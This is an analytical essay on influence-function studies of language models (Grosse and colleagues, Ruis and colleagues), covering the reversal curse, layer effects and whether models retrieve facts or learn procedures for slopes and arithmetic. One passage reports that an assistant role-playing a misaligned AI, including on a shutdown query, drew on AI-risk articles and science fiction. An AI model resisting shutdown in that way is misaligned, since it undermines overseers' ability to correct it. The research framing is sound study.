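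Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence, as long as the name came last. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost zero. When the researchers put the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply but not to zero. It stayed the same when they then deleted everything except the name. All the remaining influence therefore came from the name, and the reversed sentence taught the model nothing about who had held the office. An invented chemical compound gave the same result.

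Translation showed a similar effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one set of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. With the order reversed, the same text scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

The researchers suggest that when a model processes the words "The first President of the United States was", its lower layers turn them into increasingly abstract representations, and its upper layers then predict "George Washington". If a training document puts the name first, the lower layers process the name and the upper layers predict the office. On this account, the two orders change different weights, so what the model learns from one doesn't transfer to the other.

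Influence functions might have missed some generalisation across word orders that the model learned over a long training run, but later experiments supported the finding. According to Grosse, a team including Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented relations stated in one order and tested it on the other. The probabilities it gave to the correct answers were essentially no different from chance. This effect is now known as the reversal curse.

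This result favours retrieval over procedure, at least for facts. Someone who understands that Pfaff was the first president can answer a question about either the man or the office, whereas a model that learns only to continue from the office to the name has something closer to a stored response to a cue. Grosse and colleagues did not run the test on mathematics, however, and a method such as doing the brackets first has a natural direction anyway.

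The evidence from role-play is more mixed. When the assistant played a misaligned AI, the most influential documents for the largest model were mostly articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and for the shutdown query they were largely science fiction about lifelike machines. The researchers conclude that the assistant was imitating behaviour described in its training data, but abstractly, since they found no nearly identical sentences. They also found no influential documents about complex planning, which they treat as weak evidence that the assistant was not planning. The evidence is weak because an ability learned from a great many examples might not give any single document a high score. Similarly, if a model learned an arithmetic method from millions of worked examples, the most influential documents might reveal little about it.

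### Where in the network the influence falls

Grosse and colleagues also split the influence scores by layer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence was spread almost evenly across layers when averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 documents for each. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

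The 10,000 most influential documents for a query were also rescored using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the inflation query, the top document for both the lower and the upper layers was about the Consumer Price Index. The top document for the middle layers didn't mention the index but discussed other economic measures, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence. The middle layers generally gave the most abstract matches.

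This suggests that the largest model handles recalled facts and worked problems differently. The first part of the analysis didn't require anyone to judge how abstract a document was. The 810-million-weight model showed roughly the same pattern for facts and quotations, but no clear pattern for mathematics and programming. The researchers suspect this is because it is weaker in those subjects. Their calculation left out the attention weights, so it can't show whether those weights also work differently for facts and reasoning.

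### How well does the claim about scale hold up?

The documents Grosse and colleagues display are not always the top-ranked ones. For the largest model, they show the second-ranked document for the clips question, the third for binary search and the fourth for a query about making paperclips. They say so each time and print the higher-ranked documents elsewhere. Some of those are less impressive. The two ranked above the Java binary search are a sorting routine and a Python program that happens to contain if-else statements. For the shutdown query, three of the largest model's top ten documents have no obvious connection to machines, survival or consent: a fable about geometric shapes, a polemic about a US intelligence report and a story about a truck sale gone wrong.

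The results also depend on the filter for documents that owe their influence to a few tokens. For each document, the filter divides the square root of the sum of the squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if a single token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. The filter removes documents with a ratio above two-thirds, so when tokens share the influence equally, it removes a document with two influential tokens and keeps one with three.

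The filter can make a large difference to which document is displayed. For the inflation query, the smallest model's displayed document defines the Consumer Price Index and scored 0.122, but at least six documents scored higher. Crowdworkers summarised those six, and according to the summaries only one of them names the index. The claim that simple facts surface at every size therefore relies partly on the filter and on looking as far down as the top 100.

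The crowdworkers' summaries allow a rough numerical test of the claim. They cover the top six documents for seven queries at three model sizes, including documents the filter would remove. For each query, the table counts how many of the six meet a simple criterion for that query. These criteria are coarse, and another reader might count a few documents differently.

| Query | Criterion | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
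|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting | Contains a calculation or maths problem | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Binary search with disguised names | Contains program code | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Path of a bullet without gravity | Discusses physics | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A bargain between an AI's modules | Discusses AI | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| How inflation is measured | Names the Consumer Price Index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Who took the Ring to Mount Doom | Discusses *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 | 4 | 6 |
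| First US president | Says that it was Washington | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 42 | | 16 | 15 | 32 |

The largest model's documents are clearly more relevant, with about twice as many meeting the criteria. But relevance does not improve between 810 million and 6.4 billion weights, an eightfold increase. The smallest model did well on the bullet question, where its top document contained part of the prompt word for word. On the babysitting question, its top document was about German politics, with a score of 9.9. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the document would make the answer about 20,000 times more likely, which is hard to believe. Noise in the scores may therefore explain some of the small models' poor results.

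The counts also measure relevance rather than abstraction. For example, the inflation row improves because the larger model's documents contain the exact phrase in the completion. The crowdworkers were not neutral judges of relevance either, because they had been told that the documents might have influenced the chatbot, which encouraged them to look for connections. One suggested that some JavaScript code might have influenced the response to a question about pay in dollars because the code contained dollar signs.

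Many of the completions came from a larger assistant, so the smallest model might never have produced the solution to the clips problem on its own. If it can't follow the reasoning, the training documents that most increase the solution's probability may be those that make unusual words such as "clips" more likely. The shift from words to methods would then partly reflect which models can solve the problem, rather than a change in how models of different sizes solve problems.

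### Later measurements

Several later studies measured parts of this claim. Ruis and colleagues scored documents for models with 7 and 35 billion weights, which the next section compares. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and automatically counted how many of the ten most influential documents contained a given grammatical pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the share of documents with the pattern itself fell as training data grew, while the share with related constructions such as "the boy hurt his knee" rose. That fits the trend toward abstraction, but the other three patterns changed only modestly.

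*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that as models and their training data grow, the documents that influence a factual answer more often state the fact itself. It searched a corpus of over 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-weight model, without sampling or filtering. The finding agrees with the inflation row in the table. So larger models do not draw on more abstract documents for everything. They may draw on whichever documents are more useful for the query, which for a fact are the ones that contain it.

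*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in a model with 67 million weights, cites the finding that influential documents share fewer words with the query in larger models, and says that its own results might change at a larger scale. The researchers validated their method by training 270 models with different groups of data removed. Doing this with bigger models was not feasible for them, so they did not test the claim about scale.

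Evidence from outside influence functions also suggests that models rely less on surface features as they grow. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that larger models were much less prone to judging the relationship between two texts by how many words they share, and that longer training also reduced this tendency. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' word probabilities with those from simple statistics on short word sequences, and suggests that smaller models may have to rely more on such statistics. Neither study traced behaviour back to training documents, but both make it more plausible that the pattern in the influence scores is real.

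Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that the choice of training data generally has highly correlated effects on the predictions of small and large language models. One might expect a weaker correlation if small models learned mainly from text that shares words with a query and large ones mainly from text that shares its ideas. But two models can respond similarly to a change in the whole mix of training data and still differ in which individual documents matter most for a particular answer.

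## Do the same documents influence every question of one kind?

Grosse and colleagues had to read the influential documents to judge what a model had drawn on, but Ruis and colleagues added a test that requires no reading. If a lesson on slopes helps a model with one slope question because it teaches the method, it should help about equally with every other slope question, whatever the numbers. Documents' influence scores are similar across questions for slopes and simple arithmetic, much less so for linear equations, and hardly at all for facts. But some of this similarity comes from the layout of the answers, and the study's controls can't fully separate layout from method.

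### Models, questions and documents

Ruis and colleagues presented the study as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025. The two Command R models had trained on the same data, so the researchers could score the same sample of 5 million pretraining documents for both. With 100 queries per model, they computed a billion scores across the two models.

To find tasks that the models could do reliably, the researchers tested each model on 100 questions of each type, asking it to think step by step, and kept a type only if the model got at least 80 percent right.

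| Queries | 7B model | 35B model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 20 | none | (7 - 4) * 7 |
| Slopes | 20 | the same 20 | The slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19) |
| Linear equations | none | 20 | Solve 5x + 21 = 91 for x |
| Facts | 40 | 40, of which 16 are the same | The tallest mountain in the world and its height |
| Factual controls | 10 | 10 | The tallest mountain on an invented planet, with its name and height given in the question |
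| Reasoning controls | 10 | 10 | The number of children on a bus that has 21 children on it |

Even these tasks needed restrictions. The arithmetic questions use numbers from 0 to 20 and have positive answers. The slope questions use coordinates from 0 to 100, and no question has a fraction as its answer. For linear equations, the 35B model reached 80 percent only when the solution was positive and the unknown was called x. It scored below that with letters such as y or z, which weakens the claim that it had learned a method, because a method for solving equations doesn't depend on the letter.

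The factual questions include 20 that each model answered correctly and 20 that it got wrong, so the researchers could also study failures of recall. The models can answer the control questions by copying from the prompt, without calculating anything or recalling a fact.

The influence scores cover the whole completion, including the working, which isn't always sound. When asked for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model correctly reached 19/-19. It then wrote that it would multiply by -1 "to reverse the direction of the line", which would have given the wrong answer, but it gave the correct answer, -1. The scores for this question therefore partly show which documents encourage an unnecessary step.

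The answers come from fine-tuned versions of the models, but the researchers searched only the pretraining text. If the models learned during fine-tuning how to set out a worked solution, the scores can't show it.

### Why a shared method should align the scores

One of the slope questions uses the points (94, 62) and (95, 19), and another uses (90, 20) and (94, 64). Both require the same method of subtracting the y-coordinates, subtracting the x-coordinates and dividing, but they have different intermediate results, such as 19 - 62 = -43 in the first and 64 - 20 = 44 in the second. The table gives invented scores for four documents, first for a model that applies the method and then for a model that recalls each step.

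| Document | Method: question 1 | Method: question 2 | Recall: question 1 | Recall: question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on the slope formula | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Program that finds the equation of a line | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Page containing 19 - 62 = -43 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Page containing 64 - 20 = 44 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Ruis and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the scores for one question rise in exact proportion with those for the other, and 0 when there is no such relationship. If millions of other documents all score zero, the correlation between the two questions is 0.98 for the model that applies the method and 0.07 for the model that recalls the steps.

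Ruis and colleagues calculated this correlation over all 5 million documents for every pair of queries. They stress that the correlations within a task are statistically significant. But with so many documents, even a correlation of 0.01 would easily pass a significance test, so the size of a correlation is much more informative.

High correlations don't rule out that the model recalls some steps. If thousands of documents about slopes have a similar influence on both questions, a dozen pages that contain the intermediate results will hardly change the correlation, even if the model depends on them for the numbers. Ruis and colleagues therefore also searched the top-ranked documents for answers, as the next section describes.

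### Slopes, sums and equations

For the 7B model, documents' influence scores for two slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32. The square of this is about 0.10, so a document's score for one slope question accounts for about a tenth of the variation in its score for another. To check whether merely mentioning slopes produces this correlation, Ruis and colleagues looked at the control that states that a line's slope is -22 and then asks for the slope. Its average correlation with the slope questions was 0.05. This comparison uses only one control, and the correlation between one slope question and its control reached 0.2.

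For the 35B model, correlations between the controls and the other groups of queries averaged 0.05 to 0.10. The researchers infer that something other than reasoning, such as layout or topic, can produce a correlation of at least 0.10. The average correlation for the linear equations was only 0.16.

They then set a stricter threshold for each task, equal to the highest correlation between any of its questions and any query that did not involve reasoning. They counted how many of the 190 pairs among the task's 20 questions had a correlation above it. For the 35B model's slope questions, the threshold was 0.30.

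| Task | Pairs above the bar | Share | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% | 0.95 |

These counts are conservative because a single unusual pair can raise the threshold. On a similar count, far fewer pairs of factual questions exceeded their own threshold, only 5 of 780 for the 7B model and none for the 35B. The average correlation between factual questions was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B, as one would expect if each answer depends on its own documents.

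Ruis and colleagues concede that superficial features mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. They connect this to the model's weaker grasp of the task. But the 35B model still answered at least 80 percent of these questions correctly, and the correlation test does not establish how it did so.

The test also found no correlation between different types of reasoning question, such as arithmetic and slopes, even though calculating a slope takes two subtractions and a division. Ruis and colleagues say they found no evidence of models generalising from one type of mathematical question to another. What the models learn from the shared documents seems to be specific to a fairly narrow kind of task.

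### Is it the method or the layout?

The models often answer two slope questions with the same words and line breaks, which could produce a correlation even without a shared method. This matters for the retrieval view because filling new numbers into a remembered template is close to what Kambhampati means by approximate retrieval.

Ruis and colleagues examined individual pairs of queries to find out what produced high and low correlations.

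| Pair of queries | Model | What the completions share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 - 3) * 12 and (4 - 2) * 15 | 7B | Method, layout and a multiplication by 2 | 0.94 |
| Slopes through (94, 62), (95, 19) and through (90, 20), (94, 64) | 35B | Method and layout; only the numbers differ | 0.89 |
| The chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva | 7B | A short sentence with the answer in quotation marks | 0.63 |
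| Two slopes that both come to -22 | 7B | Method, wording and answer, but one has fewer line breaks | 0.55 |
| (5 + 6) * 10 and (6 + 10) * 6 | 7B | Method, and some of the layout | 0.49 |
| Children on a bus and marbles in a jar (controls) | 7B | Layout; neither needs a calculation | 0.38 |
| A stated slope and bananas on a tree (controls) | 35B | Very little | 0.35 |

The two slope questions with the answer -22 come closest here to an experiment on layout. Both completions use the same formula and steps and end with the same division, -22 / 1, yet the correlation is only 0.55, compared with up to 0.88 for other slope questions on the same model. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to the line breaks. The layouts may differ more than that, since elsewhere they print a quite different completion by the 7B model for one of these two questions, set out as a numbered list.

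The questions about gold and houseflies are a more serious problem for the test. They share no method or subject, and the researchers found little to link them except the form of the question and answer. Yet their scores correlate more strongly than those of the two slope questions that share an answer. This pair is an outlier, but it shows how much form alone can contribute to the correlation.

Other pairs suggest that layout is not the whole explanation. The two controls about the bus and the jar have almost identical completions, but their correlation is only 0.38, the highest that any control reached. A factual question about the Crab Nebula and its control about an invented "Goat Nebula" have similar wording but a correlation of -0.03. The last pair in the table is the strangest, because its scores correlate even though one completion is a long explanation of what a slope is and the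 other is a one-line answer about bananas. Their agreement came mostly from documents with negative scores, which correlated at 0.44, compared with about 0.2 for documents with positive scores. The researchers suggest that some documents may generally make the kind of completion these models write less likely.

The controls have much shorter completions than the slope questions. "There are 21 kids in the bus" is a single sentence, whereas a slope solution runs to about ten lines, with a formula, a substitution and a conclusion. Two copies of a ten-line template share much more layout than two copies of one sentence, so 0.38 may understate how much correlation layout can produce between slope questions. A better control would keep the template and change the method, for example by asking for the midpoint between the same two points and setting out the formula and substitution in the same way.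 If midpoint and slope questions correlated as strongly as slope questions do with one another, layout would be the better explanation.

Influence functions also give layout an advantage, because the query gradient is a sum over the completion's tokens, and a token that the model predicts with near certainty adds very little to it. In an easy calculation, the model may give a probability near 1 to 3 as the answer to 7 - 4, but much lower probabilities to openings such as "First, let's evaluate" or "To solve this". The scores would then mostly reflect the choice of wording. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the numbers hardly seemed to affect the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, whose weights they left out of the influence calculation, may determine which numbers the model writes. In that case, the correlations would reveal little about the part of the model that does the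 arithmetic.

On the other hand, layout and method overlap. If a completion begins by stating that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, that line is both part of a template and the method itself. The model has learned something about slopes from a document that makes the line more likely. Line breaks and quotation marks, however, are only layout.

Two studies from November 2026 support the suspicion about layout. In one of them, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples, including gradient-based methods related to influence functions. They fine-tuned seven language models, with up to 8 billion weights, on five datasets and examined by hand which examples each kind of method treated as neighbours. For mathematics and code, the methods tended to agree on examples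 with a similar structure, such as the same way of breaking a problem into parts or the same style of prompt. Gradient-based methods often grouped examples by structure or by the behaviour shown in the response, even when the examples shared few keywords. Some groups combined refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge-cutoff date. The study used fine-tuning data rather than pretraining documents, and the researchers inspected only 60 cases, but the results make it more plausible that the form of a completion also affects the scores for slope questions.

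Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, had more control over the training data. They trained models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic, which they wrote in four forms:

- worked examples in the same format as the test questions
- the same kind of calculation described in ordinary sentences
- the same kind of calculation as lines of code
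- isolated facts such as 88 * 2 = 176

The models had to add and then multiply, an order that never appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated the influence of each block of 512 tokens over short stretches of training. Worked examples and isolated facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as chance would predict among the most helpful 5 percent of blocks, and about as over-represented among the most harmful 5 percent. Code was only slightly over-represented, and prose descriptions appeared about as often as chance would predict, although they showed the same method. Lee and colleagues caution that the worked examples' influence reflects their match with the test format as well as their arithmetic.

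The small models' accuracy also depended heavily on format. On problems within the range of numbers they had trained on, they got up to 99 percent right in a familiar notation but at most 2 percent right when the same problems were in English. The Command R models are much larger and can follow questions in English, so the two groups are only roughly comparable. Even so, a model can learn a calculation that works on new numbers and still fail to recognise the same problem in another form.

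### How much each document contributes

The size of the influence scores is another test, because a recalled answer should depend heavily on a few documents, while an answer reached by reasoning should depend only slightly on each of many. Ruis and colleagues divided the scores by the completion's information content in nats and summed them over the top-ranked documents, such as the top 20 percent of those with positive scores.

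For both models, the documents' total influence was lower for reasoning questions than for most factual questions at every cutoff in the ranking. It also varied less across reasoning questions. The difference was greater for the 35B model, and documents with negative scores showed a similar pattern. Ruis and colleagues attribute the variation among factual questions to luck, because an answer about a particular fact depends on a few specific documents, which may or may not be among the 5 million they sampled. Reasoning, in their view, draws on more general documents, so any large sample will contain a fair number of them.

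Both the factual and the reasoning controls had higher and more variable influence per nat than the real reasoning questions, even though the model could copy every control answer from the prompt. So high influence per nat is not a reliable sign that a model is recalling a stored fact.

One possible cause is length. Suppose that every token in a completion carries 1 nat and that the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions. The gradient of a 100-token completion is then only 10 times as long as that of a single token, but the researchers divide by 100 nats, which leaves 0.1 per nat. A 4-token completion would have 0.5 per nat, so it would appear to depend five times as strongly on its documents, even if the model produced both completions in the same way. The total would also vary less for long completions because it averages over more tokens. The effect would be smaller in practice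 because the tokens in a worked solution are related to one another. But the factual answers and many of the controls are short, while the reasoning completions are long. Comparing the reasoning completions with long factual answers would show how much of the difference remains.

### A result that went the other way

The prediction covers the concentration of influence as well as its absolute size. If recall depends on a few documents, influence should be more concentrated at the top of the ranking for factual questions than for reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues found the opposite in the 35B model.

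The highest scores followed a power law, as in the earlier study by Grosse and colleagues, so they form a straight line when rank and score are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A steeper line means that influence falls off faster below the top documents. The researchers fitted a line to the 500 highest-ranked documents for each query.

| Questions | Average slope, reasoning | Average slope, facts |
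|---|---|---|
| 7B, answered correctly | -0.36 | -0.34 |
| 7B, answered incorrectly | -0.33 | -0.34 |
| 35B, answered correctly | -0.36 | -0.32 |
| 35B, answered incorrectly | -0.38 | -0.34 |

Only the difference for the 35B model's correct answers is significant at the 5 percent level, and it is not large. With a slope of -0.36, the 500th document scores about 11 percent as much as the first, and with a slope of -0.32 it scores about 14 percent as much. This difference is also in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the 7B model shows no clear difference.

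The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that models may need to see a fact many times before they memorise it, in which case many documents contribute to each factual answer. As evidence, they note that the answer to a factual question often appears in several of its most influential documents. The second is that most of the pretraining data is web pages and news, which are more likely to contain relevant facts than relevant mathematics, so useful documents continue further down the ranking for factual questions.

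The other explanation is noise. The steepest line, at -0.45, was for a question about the slope between (41, 23) and (18, 92). Its most influential document was a web page about a lunar eclipse in December 1946 as seen from Rawaki, an island in Kiribati. No other query had an unrelated document ranked first, but Ruis and colleagues noticed irrelevant documents more often in the 35B model's rankings than in the 7B model's. They add that noise ought to affect factual and reasoning questions equally, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

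If the memorisation explanation is right, it also weakens the original test. A model that needs many exposures to store a fact will show widely spread influence when it recalls that fact. Spread-out influence would then fit both recall and a learned method, so it can't count as evidence for the method in reasoning questions. The amount of influence per nat still differs in the predicted direction, but the controls behaved like facts on that measure.

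### The two models compared

Ruis and colleagues gave 36 prompts, 20 about slopes and 16 about facts, to both the 7B and 35B models. For each prompt, they correlated the two models' influence scores across the 5 million documents. The correlation averaged 0.02 overall and 0.03 for the slope questions. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model relies on very different pretraining data, and connect this to the earlier finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related documents.

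The correlation of 0.02 may have a simpler explanation than model size, which is that scores differ this much between any two training runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in separate runs that differed only in the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). Scores from different runs had almost no correlation, between -0.01 and 0.09, even though they predicted the effect of removing data well within their own run. The models were tiny and the method follows the actual steps of training, so the result may not carry over to EK-FAC scores for Command R. If it does, a correlation of 0.02 is about what one would expect, whatever the sizes of the models.

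The influence of each type of text did repeat across Lee's runs. The Command R models hint at a similar pattern, as their top 100 lists have in common six documents that demonstrate how to calculate a slope. Two models can thus benefit from the same kind of lesson while sharing very few of their most influential documents.

Ruis and colleagues also compared the size of the scores in the 7B and 35B models. Among the 50,000 most positively influential documents for the shared factual questions, 81 percent of the scores were higher for the 35B model, and they were 1.9 times as high on average. For the slope questions, only 54 percent were higher, and the average ratio was 1.3. The researchers take this to mean that the larger model learns more from the same documents, mainly about facts. Among the most negatively influential documents, however, the 35B model's scores were 1.53 times as large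 for slopes but only 0.85 times as large for facts, so much of the larger model's added sensitivity on slope questions comes from documents that make its answers less likely.

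## Are the answers among the most influential documents?

Correlations between questions can't show whether a model recalls the answers to individual reasoning steps from a few pages, so Ruis and colleagues looked for the answers in the 500 documents ranked most influential for each query. They found the answers to many factual questions but to only two reasoning questions. This is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't recall the answer to each arithmetic step. The evidence is much weaker for slopes and linear equations, because they found hardly any step answers for those tasks even further down the ranking.

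### How the search worked

Excluding controls, each model had 80 queries. Pairing each query with its top 500 documents gives 40,000 pairs per model, which the researchers narrowed down using two methods.

The researchers searched the top 100 documents for answers using keywords. They wrote the keywords for factual questions by hand. For a question about the world's smallest mammal, the bumblebee bat, these ranged from the animal's full name to "bee", "bat" and "small". For reasoning questions, they used a program, which generated about 50 keywords for 5x + 21 = 91, including "91 - 21 = 70", "70 divided by 5 equals 14" and the bare numbers 5, 14 and 70. A document with one keyword counted as a hit. This produced many false positives, so the researchers read the hits to find the real answers.

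The researchers used Command R+, a more capable Cohere model with about 100 billion weights, to search all 500 documents for the answers. They gave it one calculation and one document at a time and asked whether the document contained the result. If it answered yes, it had to copy out the passage and explain its decision, and the researchers checked these passages by hand. Command R+ found every answer that the keyword search had found, and some more.

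A factual answer had to appear in a single document, while the steps of a reasoning answer could be spread over several. But a reasoning answer also has more parts to find, two for an arithmetic question or an equation and three for a slope.

### What turned up

Ruis and colleagues report finding the answers to 55 percent of factual queries among the most influential documents for the 7B model, and 30 percent for the 35B. They found complete answers to two of the 40 reasoning queries for the 7B model and to none for the 35B. The paper gives the 7B reasoning result as 7.4 percent, although two of 40 is 5 percent. The researchers' plain-language account describes the percentages as shares of the queries that the model answered correctly, and 7.4 percent is two out of 27. On that basis, the factual percentages correspond to 11 and 6 of the 20 questions that each model got right.

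| Queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, answered correctly | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Factual, answered wrongly | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Reasoning | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The difference between the first two rows is less informative than it looks, because the scores measure influence on the model's own completion. If that completion was wrong, there is little reason to expect documents with the correct answer to rank high.

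Answers to questions about well-known facts often appeared several times among the most influential documents. For the tallest mountain, the answer was in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7. The top one is a list of trivia questions and answers that includes one about the highest mountain. Some of the documents were in other languages, such as a Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old who had climbed Everest. For the question about Belgium, a French report on Belgian politics that mentions Brussels as the capital was influential. These foreign-language documents share little with the English completions except names, figures and the fact itself, so similar wording can't easily explain their high ranks.

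The 35B model's questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, so its lower figure does not show that it relies less on stored facts.

The search also missed many facts that a model must have recalled. For the 7B, it found no answer for 9 of the 20 questions answered correctly. Both models correctly answered that a housefly larva is called a maggot. A pest-control company's page with this answer ranked sixth for the 35B, but Ruis and colleagues found no highly influential document with the answer for the 7B. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the 30 to 55 percent as a low rate, alongside work in which ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that support a fact. A missing answer to one question is therefore little evidence about whether the model recalled it, and the useful evidence is the difference between factual and reasoning questions as groups.

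### Were the step answers there to find?

Answers might be missing from the top 500 because they aren't in the sample at all, so Ruis and colleagues also searched a subset of the 5 million documents for answers outside the top 500, again using keywords and Command R+. They found documents with the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries (another passage in their plain-language account says 11), but a full answer for only one.

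For that query, the two step answers were in documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351. The second is about 2,650 places from the bottom, so the method estimates that it made the completion less likely, although it contains one of the results the model needed. For (5 + 4) * 2, the post about a number puzzle contains a step answer and ranked 2,140. That is well outside the top 500 but ahead of more than 99.9 percent of the sample. The post consists largely of sums, so it might rank that high for an arithmetic question even without the step answer.

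For the slope and equation queries, the researchers found answers to only three steps outside the top 500. This is unsurprising, because the slope questions use a much wider range of numbers than the arithmetic questions. There are 441 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 20 and 10,201 from 0 to 100, and people write 5 + 4 much more often than 19 - 62. The researchers expect their search missed more step answers, but they can't show that there were many.

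The absence of step answers from the top 500 is therefore most informative for arithmetic, where the sample contained documents with the step answers for most questions, but the method usually ranked them below hundreds of others. For slopes and equations, the absence mostly reflects how few such documents the sample contained. The next section considers whether rare documents elsewhere in the training data could still supply the answers.

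A rough calculation gives the counts to expect if the 7B model recalled every step. Suppose each step's answer reached the top 500 as often as a factual answer did, 55 percent of the time, and independently of the other steps. Both step answers would then appear for about 30 percent of arithmetic questions, or 6 of 20, and all three would appear for about 17 percent of slope questions, or 3 of 20. The researchers found 2 such arithmetic questions and no such slope questions.

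At the 30 percent rate, we would expect to find complete answers to about 2 of the 20 equations and fewer than 1 of the 20 slopes for the 35B model. Finding none is therefore close to what we might see even if the model recalled every step. This calculation is crude, since step answers may be more or less common in the sample than facts, but it suggests that most of the evidence against recall comes from the 7B model.

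### The counts of answer documents

In an appendix, Ruis and colleagues count documents instead of queries. They combine the answers found at the top of the rankings with those from the wider search, then check how many of the documents containing these answers are in the top 0.02 percent.

| Documents found | 7B: all | 7B: top 0.02% | 35B: all | 35B: top 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a step answer | 43 | 9 (21%) | 7 | 4 (57%) |
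| With a factual answer | 73 | 35 (48%) | 17 | 15 (88%) |

In both models, documents with factual answers were more likely to rank high than documents with step answers. Four of the 7B model's nine high-ranking documents with step answers make up the two complete solutions found earlier. The other five each answer a single step and don't combine into a solution.

All four percentages are too high because the researchers missed more of the low-ranking documents than the high-ranking ones. They had Command R+ read every document in the top 500, but searched only part of the remaining sample, using keywords. There is no way to know whether this inflated the percentages equally. If low-ranking step answers were harder to find, perhaps because people write sums in so many ways, the true gap between step answers and factual answers would be larger. If low-ranking factual answers were harder to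 find, perhaps because they were in other languages, the gap would be smaller.

There are also too few documents to draw a conclusion about the 35B model. If two more of the seven with step answers had ranked high, the share would have been 86 percent, almost the same as for facts. The difference for the 7B model is harder to attribute to chance, although the documents are not independent because several contain the answer to the same question.

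The documents containing step answers also tend to be about arithmetic, and could rank high for that reason alone. The order-of-operations worksheet described earlier, for example, ranked second for (5 - 3) * 12. It simplifies 8(6 - 2) ÷ 2(5 - 3) by working out the brackets, so a reader has to notice that (5 - 3) has become 2 to find the step answer. The other step, 2 * 12 = 24, was in a document ranked 68. A better test would compare a document's rank for the question that needs its step answer with its ranks for other questions of the same type.

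The worksheet also ranked high for about half of the other arithmetic questions, which don't need that step. The pest-control page, by contrast, was in the top ten only for the question about houseflies. The trivia list was in the top ten for four of the 40 factual questions, and it also contains the answer to one about the largest ocean. The worksheet seems to influence the model by showing a method, though its format may also contribute, since it sets out short calculations line by line, as the model's completions do.

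### What ranked high instead

The slope questions give the clearest examples of documents that teach a method. Ruis and colleagues found 20 different documents in the top 100 lists that show how to calculate a slope, 7 in code and 13 in equations.

| Documents showing how to calculate a slope | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope questions with at least one in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total appearances in the top 100 lists | 38 | 51 |
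| Different documents | 18 | 8 |

One of the documents is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them. It first checks whether the line is vertical, then computes the slope as (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1). Another is a multiple-choice question that asks for the slope of a line through two points P and Q and gives the formula as the correct answer. Neither document contains numerical coordinates, so neither could supply an intermediate result such as 19 - 62 = -43. If their scores are right, these documents influenced the completions through the method or its notation.

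The 35B model's eight documents also recur more often, appearing in the lists for about six questions each on average, compared with about two for the 7B model's eighteen. This would be expected if the larger model solved slope questions more uniformly, and it agrees with the higher correlations between its slope scores.

However, these slope documents fill only about 2 percent of the 2,000 places in the twenty lists for the 7B model and 2.6 percent for the 35B. The researchers searched for them by hand, so they may have missed some. They also don't know how many other slope lessons the sample contains, so we can't tell whether such lessons usually rank high or only occasionally.

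To describe the rest of the top 500, the researchers asked Command R+ to label how each document relates to its question, choosing one or more labels from a list. Each task has 10,000 question-document pairs.

For arithmetic, the model labelled 4,691 pairs as similar operations on other numbers, such as much larger or smaller ones, and 2,246 as similar operations on similar numbers. It also found code containing arithmetic in 4,038 pairs. The procedural view predicts that influential documents will do the same kind of calculation with different numbers. For slopes, similar operations on similar numbers were more common, with 7,312 pairs for the 7B model.

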